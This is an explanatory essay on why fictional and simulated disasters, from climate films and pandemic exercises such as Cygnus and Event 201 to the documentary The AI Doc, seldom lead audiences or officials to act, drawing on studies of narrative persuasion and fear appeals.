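Defenders of climate fiction object that studies of a single work measure the wrong effect. Schneider-Mayerson argues that the effect of one message fades but repeated messages reinforce one another, so the public needs a constant stream of climate stories. Howell allows that a film may gradually add to concern or prepare people to respond to the next event. A film might also recruit a few committed activists, or give the public a common way of picturing the danger, without much affecting the average viewer.

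There is a little evidence on whether these films draw people into activism. In Howell's 2009 follow-up, seven of the 162 respondents said *The Age of Stupid* had led them to become active, or more active, in a campaigning group. Twenty had sent a message to a politician, and 12 had attended a rally outside the Scottish Parliament. But over a third of this audience had been active in a campaigning group before seeing the film. *The Day After Tomorrow* had a more typical audience, and fewer than 3 percent of the viewers surveyed in Norwich expected to join an environmental group or lobby the government.

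*The Age of Stupid* also led to a new campaign, though the film's director started it, not its audience. In September 2009 Franny Armstrong launched 10:10, which asked people and organizations to cut their emissions by 10 percent in 2010. She did this partly because the film had offered so few solutions.

Howell's finding about old habits is a reason to be cautious when activists recall that a film changed their lives, though some of them must be right.

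There is somewhat better evidence that *The Day After Tomorrow* gave people a shared vocabulary. When Reusswig and colleagues asked German viewers for an example of something they had learned, 19 percent mentioned the role of ocean currents and 15 percent mentioned sudden cooling or an ice age. In the United States, viewers were more likely than nonviewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate change à la Hollywood* credits the publicity around the film with a "mini boom" of interest in the climate among people who had paid it little attention. Emmerich's film seems to have introduced many people to a real scientific concern, along with an ice age that scientists considered very improbable. It would be hard to find out whether the idea lasted, because researchers would have to compare viewers with nonviewers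 years later, when many of the nonviewers would have heard about it elsewhere.

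## Pandemic thrillers and exercises before COVID-19

Filmmakers and officials had imagined a severe pandemic many times before COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020. The real pandemic makes it possible to check what governments had done with these warnings, most of which came from exercises rather than films. In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts talk through their decisions as a scripted scenario unfolds. In larger exercises, staff also work in real operations centers as if the crisis were happening.

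Organizers filmed some exercises for the public, while governments held others in private to find faults in their own plans. The private exercises should be a favorable test of whether a simulated disaster can substitute for a real one in prompting action, because their audience has the power to act.

### Contagion

Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* opened in September 2011. An American businesswoman catches a new virus in Macau and dies soon after getting home to Minneapolis. The film follows her widower and the scientists trying to develop a vaccine, while looters empty the shops and a blogger promotes a worthless herbal cure.

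Scott Burns, the screenwriter of *Contagion*, took advice from Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who had helped eradicate smallpox, and Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University. Lipkin helped design the fictional virus, modeling it on Nipah, which had passed from bats to pigs to people in Malaysia in the late 1990s. Characters explain how to calculate the number of people each patient infects and practice social distancing, a term few viewers would have known.

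*Contagion* earned more than twice its budget, but nobody seems to have surveyed viewers before and after they saw it in 2011. There is also no sign that it changed any government's plans before 2020.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter has the best claim of any of these exercises to have changed policy. A biodefense center at Johns Hopkins University and three other organizations held it near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, terrorists have released smallpox in shopping malls in three states, and the country has only about 12 million doses of vaccine. After two simulated weeks, there are 16,000 cases in 25 states. The organizers concluded that the country needed much more vaccine, hospitals that could take a sudden rush of patients, and leaders who understood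 epidemics.

Nunn described the exercise to Congress that July. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly watched a video of it shortly after the September 11 attacks. In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine to have enough for every American. Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002.

But the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, came between the exercise and the order. Congress had heard about Dark Winter in July but hadn't voted for anything on this scale. The government had also ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. The attacks therefore explain the money better than the exercise does. Dark Winter may have influenced how the government spent it, since the real attacker had used anthrax, which doesn't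 spread from person to person.

The vaccine was also the easiest recommendation to carry out, because the government could buy it. But when officials asked about 500,000 health workers to be vaccinated in 2003, only about 40,000 agreed. Hospital capacity improved even less. A Defense Department report on a 2015 anthrax exercise found that the government as a whole still lacked the capacity to expand its response, according to GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021).

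### Clade X and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins center designed two later exercises for a public audience. It streamed Clade X live from Washington on 15 May 2018. Former officials and one serving member of Congress played the president's advisers in a scenario where a terrorist group released an engineered virus that killed 150 million people in 20 months. The organizers called for the ability to make vaccines against a new disease within months, a stronger public health system, and a national plan for using every hospital in a catastrophe.

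That same month, the White House broke up the National Security Council's global health security office and moved its work elsewhere. No official had to respond to the recommendations from Clade X, and few of the recommendations had made visible progress by 2020. Scientists produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but they built on research that had begun long before the exercise.

Event 201 took place in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation as partners. Fifteen people from business, government and public health, including the head of China's disease control agency, discussed a fictional new coronavirus that had passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organizers recommended larger international stockpiles, plans for keeping trade and travel going, and a joint effort by governments and media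 companies against misinformation. They published these recommendations on 17 January 2020, when the real coronavirus had already reached Thailand and Japan. Event 201 had the most accurate scenario of all these exercises, but it came too late for anyone to act on it.

### Britain's private exercises

Britain held the three-day Exercise Cygnus in October 2016 and had more than three years to act on its results before COVID-19. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons. They responded to the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

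The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) records that Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May told a ministerial committee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. Its members agreed that the government should consider asking people in nonessential jobs to stay at home, and should study more radical ways to limit transmission. But nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus. The officials who wrote the work plan two months later left both ideas out, and the committee never met again. The board responsible for the plan did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

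In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some work on managing large numbers of deaths, but they had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

A smaller exercise had more closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts to trace. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health didn't assign the actions to anyone, and neither document was ever completed.

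### Crimson Contagion

The largest American rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, ended less than five months before COVID-19 reached the United States. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the main exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China spread a new strain of bird flu, which appears first in Chicago and is expected to kill 586,000 Americans.

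HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes many of the problems that arose in spring 2020. In the exercise, HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or medicines, and would be competing with other countries to import them. Participants didn't know how to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private manufacturers. States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion.

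HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later told GAO that they had not acted on the findings before the pandemic began. They can't fairly be blamed for not building mask factories in five months, but many of the problems were old. GAO examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks between 2009 and 2019 and found 155 weaknesses that involved more than one department, most often in coordination and information sharing.

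The exercise did give some people useful practice. Government Technology reports that dozens of Connecticut health officials took part and that many of them were leading the state's COVID-19 response the next spring.

### Why the findings led to so little

Exercise Alice is the clearest case of findings that no one was responsible for acting on. In the United States, each department reviewed its own exercises, but according to GAO, the departments did not routinely examine the results together or look for the causes of recurring problems. A weakness that fell between two departments' responsibilities could therefore appear in report after report without either having to fix it.

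Preparation also lost money and staff to more urgent work. In August 2017 the head of Britain's emergency planning secretariat warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to the work after Cygnus. From late 2018, planners moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers told the inquiry that Yellowhammer also helped, because it brought in 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of medicine. Hallett accepts some of this but concludes that the Cygnus program, which was already behind schedule, would have finished late anyway.

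The scenarios limited what anyone could learn from the exercises. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so participants never practiced stopping it. No British exercise covered mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett writes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". This criticism fits the United States less well. Of the 71 American exercises from 2009 to 2019 whose scenarios GAO could identify, 22 involved natural influenza and 24 involved deliberate attacks, but only 13 involved another natural disease in people.

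Secrecy kept people who might have demanded action from taking part in the exercises or learning what they found. Only eight of 42 local emergency planning groups took part in Cygnus. The association representing local councils saw the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Care home companies and the nurses' professional body also had no chance to learn from Cygnus, although it had shown that hospitals might move patients into social care. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) was marked "For Official Use Only". Under the handling instructions for the final version, readers had to keep it in a locked container. HHS released it in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

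Publicity alone would not have been enough, as Clade X shows. But nurses who had read in 2017 that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic could at least have complained about a specific official finding. Cygnus also had no bereaved families asking about it, whereas organized groups of relatives formally took part in the COVID-19 inquiry.

### Countries that had lived through an outbreak

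South Korea and Taiwan did much more to prepare after real outbreaks than Britain did after simulated ones. After MERS, South Korea built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS, a related disease that spread through Asia in 2003. Both countries traced and isolated their first COVID-19 cases within days. Geography and politics also differ, so experience can't explain everything, but South Korea's laboratories were a direct response to MERS.

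Britain had also experienced a real outbreak, the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but it turned out to be mild, and Hallett says it gave governments a false sense of security. Real outbreaks therefore mobilized preparation only where they had gone badly, and a mild one may have done more harm than another exercise would have.

### Matt Hancock and the viewers of 2020

In February 2021 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, said *Contagion* had shaped his approach to vaccines. According to BBC's *Covid*, he said the film had shown how important it was to secure enough doses, and that there would be a "huge row" over who got them first. He had therefore insisted on ordering enough for the whole population. The government had also set out its order of priority early, whereas the authorities in the film allocate the vaccine by lottery.

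According to STV News' *How the movie Contagion inspired UK's vaccine plans*, Hancock added that the film was not his main source of advice. Britain also had a Vaccine Taskforce, set up in April 2020, and a standing committee of experts on who should be vaccinated first. They would have raised both issues without the film. In *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, Bush (2021) suspected that praising the film also let Hancock avoid drawing attention to failures outside his department. *Contagion* may have made Hancock more insistent, but the evidence for that is mainly his own account.

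Hancock told the inquiry that he had been briefed on the Cygnus exercise and on the board carrying out its lessons, and "found that reassuring". The briefing led him to think that somebody was dealing with the problem, whereas the film had left him picturing people fighting over a vaccine.

As COVID-19 spread, *Contagion* rose from the 270th most popular older film in the Warner Bros. catalog in December 2019 to the second within months. Several of its actors recorded public health messages with scientists from Columbia University.

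The psychologist Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people in 2020 about their taste in films and how they were coping. Horror fans reported less distress, and fans of zombie, alien invasion and apocalyptic films also reported feeling better prepared. The researchers suggested that frightening stories let people practice for real danger. But people who enjoy such films may have been calmer or more interested in disasters to begin with, and the study did not test whether watching *Contagion* made anyone safer.

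### Event 201 as supposed proof of a plot

In January 2020 people began sharing clips of Event 201 as evidence that Bill Gates and others had predicted the pandemic or planned it. Johns Hopkins replied on 24 January that the exercise had not been a prediction. The rumor kept spreading, and that August the conspiracy film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* made Event 201 central to its story. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became the American health secretary in February 2025, devoted a chapter of a 2021 bestseller to pandemic exercises, presenting them as drills for suspending civil liberties.

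The timing and subject of the coronavirus exercise held shortly before COVID-19 were much less remarkable than they looked. Coronaviruses had already caused SARS and MERS, so they were an obvious choice for a scenario. Exercises were also common. The US Government Accountability Office counted 74 involving more than one federal department from 2009 to 2019, with at least three every year, so almost any new outbreak would have come soon after one.

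Even so, the backlash is a drawback of rehearsing in public. A film company or university that stages a disaster has a script, a budget and sponsors, and if the disaster happens, all of these can look like evidence of guilt. Event 201 was especially vulnerable because its scenario was so accurate, and its advice on fighting misinformation didn't protect it.

### COVID-19 as a focusing event

The rehearsals had failed, and less than a year into COVID-19, DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even the real pandemic met only part of the definition of a focusing event. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it was not sudden, it struck the whole world rather than one place or community, and American officials knew about it before the public did.

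DeLeo and colleagues compared outbreaks since 1995 with mentions of the diseases in the *New York Times* and in congressional speeches, and found that COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on both. Congress passed 11 laws about it between March and August 2020. Nearly all paid for relief, testing or treatment, or relaxed the rules of existing programs, and none was designed to prevent another pandemic. The researchers expected broader reform once the emergency was over and said their findings would need revisiting.

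Some reform followed. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. But the Trump administration left it nearly unstaffed in 2025, and that August HHS canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects, which used the technology behind some of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization. The other members had adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they still had to negotiate its most disputed part, on sharing viruses and the vaccines developed from them.

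Britain has made more progress on the specific failures of Cygnus. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and, within six, a plan for who will do what. She gave the governments six months to respond, and they had done so by January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. That June, the UK Government (2025) published a progress update and marked one of her recommendations, for regular reports to Parliament on preparedness, as closed. That autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus nine years earlier.

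## Why fictional harm seldom leads to action

Many of the officials who took part in pandemic exercises had the power to act on the findings, but most findings led to no action. Film audiences have far less power, and their concern usually faded within months. Experiments show that stories change beliefs and that frightening messages change behavior, so part of the reason for inaction must be what happens after a story has had its first effect.

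### Absorption and disbelief

Much of a story's influence seems to come from narrative transportation, or absorption in its events. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave students "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. The students then answered questions about how absorbed they had been, such as whether their minds had wandered, and about things the story implied without stating, such as how often fatal stabbings happen. Across three experiments with 440 students, those who were more absorbed thought stabbings were more common and the world less just.

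To check whether people who already thought the world violent and unjust found the story more absorbing, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read it. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers directly varied how absorbed readers were. Students read a story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who cannot bring themselves to kill each other. Some read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty to friends, the normal readers averaged 4.86 and the distracted readers 4.65. Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so the distraction removed more than half of the story's effect.

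Absorption may work by reducing counter-arguing, the silent objections people make to a speech or an advertisement. Green and Brock asked 69 readers of the murder story to circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the other half circled between 10 and 11. Causation could also run in reverse, since noticing a mistake can break a reader's absorption.

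Labeling a story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference. So when a film fails to prompt action, it is not necessarily because viewers discount what they know is invented. An absorbed viewer accepts only what the plot implies, and *The Day After* implied nothing about whether a nuclear freeze would prevent a war.

### The size of the effects

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined the results of earlier experiments. Exposure to a story correlated with agreement with it at 0.17 for beliefs and intentions and 0.19 for attitudes. The correlation for behavior was 0.23, but only five studies had measured it. If the groups were about equal in size, these correlations correspond to effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations.

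*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a larger and newer analysis, found somewhat smaller effects across 77 experiments with films, television and radio dramas. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved in the intended direction by 0.28 standard deviations on attitudes, 0.30 on intentions and 0.21 on behavior, so stories can lead to action.

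But most of these experiments concerned health or prejudice, and the action was often one such as getting a medical test. Effects were also smaller in field experiments than in the laboratory, averaging 0.11 across all outcomes, with a margin of error that included zero. Only four studies measured how important people considered an issue, which is close to salience, and their average effect was too uncertain to interpret.

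The same average effect on behavior also moves far fewer people to a rare act than to a common one. Suppose that willingness to act follows a bell curve, and that a story raises it by 0.21 standard deviations. If 10 percent of people would have taken a medical test anyway, about 14 percent now do, or about 40 more people per 1,000. If one person in 1,000 would have joined a campaign anyway, about two in 1,000 now do.

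### Facts that outlast the feeling

Some effects of stories may grow with time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) had people read a story about a kidnapping in which the characters make factual claims, some false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A control group read an unrelated story. On a nine-point scale, belief in the true version of these claims was 0.34 points lower than in the control group among readers questioned immediately, and 0.61 points lower among those questioned two weeks later.

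Appel and Richter suggest that readers remembered the claims but forgot that they came from fiction. They did not test this explanation, and only 81 people took part. Their finding also concerns incidental facts rather than urgency or political views. Still, it suggests that viewers might remember a film's facts, right or wrong, for longer than they feel moved to act.

Later research offers less support for the idea that a story's persuasive effect grows over time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared stories with non-narrative messages. The stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 when researchers asked again, up to six months later. The advantage was small and stayed about the same, which could happen even if both kinds of message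 lost influence at the same rate. Rahmani and colleagues note that effects declined in almost all studies that measured them in both the short and long term.

### Fear with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behavior by describing a threat to the audience. People often say that such messages backfire. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to them in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn against whoever is frightening them, or avoid the subject and play down the danger.

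The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the "extended parallel process model" to explain why fear sometimes leads to these reactions and sometimes to sensible precautions. She introduced the model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* and later applied it to public warnings in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995).

In Witte's account, people who hear a warning first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. Those who believe they can avert the danger try to control it, for example by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Those who don't believe it try to control their fear instead, by denying the risk,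 refusing to think about it or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

Witte's "critical point" is the point at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Past it, a more frightening message should produce more denial and less action.

A warning can fail because people don't feel threatened or because they don't think they can do anything about the threat. In 1988 American health and environmental officials urged most households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people did it, because they didn't think their own homes were dangerous. By contrast, Witte places nuclear accidents and fallout among the dangers that people find most threatening and feel least able to do anything about. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two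 French nuclear power stations, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened.

Witte's model needs some adjustment for politics. She counts angry protest against a nearby reactor, like denial, as a way of controlling fear. Anger is a failure for a health official whose advice people reject, but it may be an antinuclear campaigner's whole purpose. The model also does not neatly fit the households surveyed after *The Day After*, who reported less efficacy but a stronger intention to take part in antinuclear activities.

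*Appealing to Fear* (2015), the largest review of fear appeals, combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. The psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which contradicts the claim that they always backfire. The appeals worked better with efficacy statements, which assure people that they can carry out the recommended response and that it will help. Without such statements, they were weaker but did not backfire. They also worked better when people had to do something only once, so they may suit a campaign less well if it needs people to keep coming to meetings.

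Researchers still disagree about how far to trust this kind of result. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Some fields also have little evidence on what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study measured behavior, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

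Most of this research concerns people protecting themselves, such as by using sunscreen, where the person who acts gets the benefit. But someone who goes to an antinuclear rally gives up a day, hardly changes the chance of war, and would benefit just as much from a treaty if they stayed home. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in the 1960s. Because one person's effort can't avert a political danger, an honest efficacy statement is much harder to write for it than for a medical one.

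### Picturing an outcome

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. John Carroll tested it before the 1976 presidential election by asking people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Participants then rated the victory they had imagined as more likely.

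Trying to imagine an outcome can make it seem less likely if the outcome is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that were harder to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also tried to imagine having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine the unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to.

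A film can help by showing viewers a disaster they could not have imagined on their own. But it shows only one version, and viewers may judge the danger by whether that version seems possible, as German audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow* perhaps did.

Vivid examples can mislead people in the other direction too. Appel and Richter describe an experiment in which accounts of individual incidents in news reports about carjackings gave readers a distorted idea of what usually happens. The distortion was greater a week later.

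Imagining can lead to action when the action is easy. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported an experiment in which some Arizona residents imagined themselves enjoying cable television, while others only heard about its advantages. When the cable company later offered them the service, about 47 percent of the first group subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the second. Viewers of a disaster film, by contrast, usually picture the disaster rather than themselves doing something to prevent it, and often nobody asks them to do anything afterwards.

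### Stories about one's own life

A danger can seem likely and still feel remote. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would care more about a policy problem after helping to write a story in which it disrupted their own lives. An AI system wrote an opening scene based on participants' answers to questions about themselves. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or ignoring phrases the system suggested.

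In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, the main group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second, with 894 participants, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert-written story on the same subject, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

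| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

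The two dangers came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but attitudes toward satellite security changed much more than attitudes toward science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had firm opinions about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In that experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject, and the effect on the others was close to zero. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also measured attitudes with different questions.

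If it is right, it would help explain why *The Day After* did not change opinions about the nuclear freeze, which Americans had already been debating for years.

Some participants' complaints suggest that personal stories can also leave the link to policy unclear. In the first experiment, about 13 percent of the critical comments came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. In the second, about 17 percent of the criticisms were that the story did not explain how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent it. One participant also found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

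The researchers relied on self-reports collected immediately after the writing task and did not check whether participants later did anything. Their closest measure of action was whether participants said they would oppose politicians who cut funding for satellite security. Participants who had written a personal story were 0.41 standard deviations more willing to do so than those who had read the expert's.

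### From ten million viewers to a few thousand activists

Suppose 10 million people watch a frightening film. Every rate in the table is an illustrative assumption. The first two rates together imply that 3 percent of viewers intend to do something political, close to the upper limit of what the Norwich survey of *The Day After Tomorrow* found.

| Stage | Assumed rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
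| Watch the film | | 10,000,000 |
| Become more concerned | 15 percent of viewers | 1,500,000 |
| Intend to write to a politician, go to a meeting or join a group | 20 percent of those more concerned | 300,000 |
| Do it | 10 percent of those who intend to | 30,000 |
| Are still active a year later | 10 percent of those who act | 3,000 |

Only 3,000 of the film's 10 million viewers are still active after a year, even though it worried 1.5 million of them. Some of the 3,000 would probably have become active anyway. If a third of them would have, the film has added 2,000 activists, which could still matter to a small movement.

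Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them has the same effect as doubling the audience. Filmmakers mostly influence the size of the audience and how concerned it becomes, while campaigners have more influence over the last two rates. If good organizing raised the share who act from 10 to 40 percent, and the share still active after a year from 10 to 20 percent, the same film would produce 24,000 activists, as many as it would produce with an audience of 80 million and no such organizing.

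### An invitation, a group and a demand

Even a strong movement can fail to turn most of its sympathizers into participants, as a Dutch study shows. In 1983, one of the largest peace movements in Europe held a one-day demonstration against cruise missiles in The Hague. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) interviewed people in a community near Amsterdam about it. About three-quarters sympathized with the cause, but only about one in ten intended to go, and about 4 percent of the whole sample went.

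The largest share of people dropped out between sympathizing and intending to act, so a film that only increases sympathy can't help much. An invitation can help because it gives people a date and a place, and it is harder to refuse when it comes from a friend. Organizers could have invited the people who called antinuclear groups after *The Day After* to a meeting that week.

Belonging to a group also helps people act on their intentions. Doug McAdam (1986) studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Everyone he compared had applied and been accepted, so they already supported the cause. Those who went had more ties to other volunteers and to political organizations than those who dropped out, but the two groups' attitudes differed little. Belonging to a group also partly solves Olson's problem,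 because members can see others contributing and their own absence will be noticed.

A specific demand supplies the part of Witte's model that most disaster films leave out. Nearly every politician shares the aim of preventing nuclear war, but when a campaign calls for a vote for the freeze resolution, its supporters know what to ask for and can find out whether they got it. The demand must also seem achievable, and by late 1983 it was becoming harder to believe that the freeze was.

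All of this takes longer to prepare than viewers' concern usually lasts. If a group waits until after the broadcast to look for a meeting hall and agree on its demands, most of the audience may have stopped thinking about the film by the time the group is ready.

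## Films, scenarios and documentaries about AI catastrophe

Some campaigners have set out to repeat *The Day After* with AI as the danger. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, have said since 2023 that the world needs "a Day After for AI". In March 2026 they presented *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary in which they both appear, as a film that might meet that need.

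In *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode for the documentary's release, Harris says that ABC's film was no "magic bullet" but credits it with crystallizing a mass movement. That movement was already past its peak when the film aired. Raskin quotes Reagan's diary on doing "all we can" to prevent nuclear war but omits what Reagan wrote about needing a deterrent. ABC's film is therefore a weaker precedent than they suggest, though their own film could still have done better than ABC's.

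### The AI Doc

The co-director, Daniel Roher, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He first interviews people who fear AI, some of whom think it could cause human extinction. His wife tells him to find hope, so he talks to optimists, who describe what AI could do for medicine. Unable to reconcile the two groups' views, he questions the heads of three of the five leading AI companies, and they don't reassure him either. The film ends with the question of what people should do now and some ways to get involved.

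The film has no scene comparable to the burning of Kansas City. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, explains that nuclear war has one obvious worst case, which a filmmaker can show and everyone can agree to avoid. AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies", so the filmmakers built theirs around Roher's family instead. The lack of a single worst case is a handicap for a campaign, because one viewer may leave worried about jobs, another about biological weapons and a third about a data center on nearby farmland, and they would want different laws.

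Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point to another difference from 1983. Viewers of *The Day After* had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover.

Harris hopes *The AI Doc* will create common knowledge, meaning that viewers will know about the problem and know that others know too. *The Day After* could do that because much of the country watched it on the same night. *The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). Takings fell 61 percent the next weekend, and the film made $1,271,825 over its two-week run.

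At an assumed average ticket price of $11.50, that comes to about 110,000 tickets, or one for every 3,000 Americans. *The Day After* had about 900 times as many viewers in one evening. By a similar estimate, *An Inconvenient Truth* sold about 30 times as many tickets.

Many more people have probably seen *The AI Doc* at home. It went on sale for home viewing on 14 April and later streamed on Peacock. In September, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. The number who did is certainly much smaller. The most popular English-language film on Netflix that week, a Tyler Perry comedy, had 9.7 million views (The Futon Critic, *Netflix Top 10*, 2026), so *The AI Doc* can't have had more than that on Netflix that week. *A House of Dynamite* had more than twice as many in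 its first three days.

### What viewers could do next

Unlike the makers of *The Day After*, the film's supporters gave worried viewers something to do. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for people who have just seen the film, offers a discussion guide and a "roadmap" of seven principles for laws, product design and social norms. It also invites viewers to join a campaign called the Human Movement.

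By 5 April, 6,948 people had signed up for the newsletter on the film's website, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'*. That is about one for every 15 tickets sold by then. Signing up for a newsletter takes much less commitment than joining a group, so the rate is less impressive than it looks beside *The Day After Tomorrow*, after which hardly anyone in the Norwich audience expected to join one. Some subscribers may also have been followers of Harris who had not seen the film. The number of people still active in the Human Movement a year later would be better evidence.

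Other groups have used the film to promote their own policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, published a viewers' guide that argues for a long-term international ban on developing it. The film presents the lack of safety testing as a major concern, but the guide argues that even excellent testing would leave the world in extreme danger. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) used the film to tell Congress that it could not stay passive. As with *The Day After*, people who want different policies can recommend the film because it doesn't endorse any of them.

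One viewer, in a review on Slashdot, found the advice to get involved hollow and complained that the film placed the burden on its audience. Among professional critics, the *New York Times* found parts of it fascinating but the whole more confusing than clarifying, while Mashable predicted that viewers would feel less helpless by the end.

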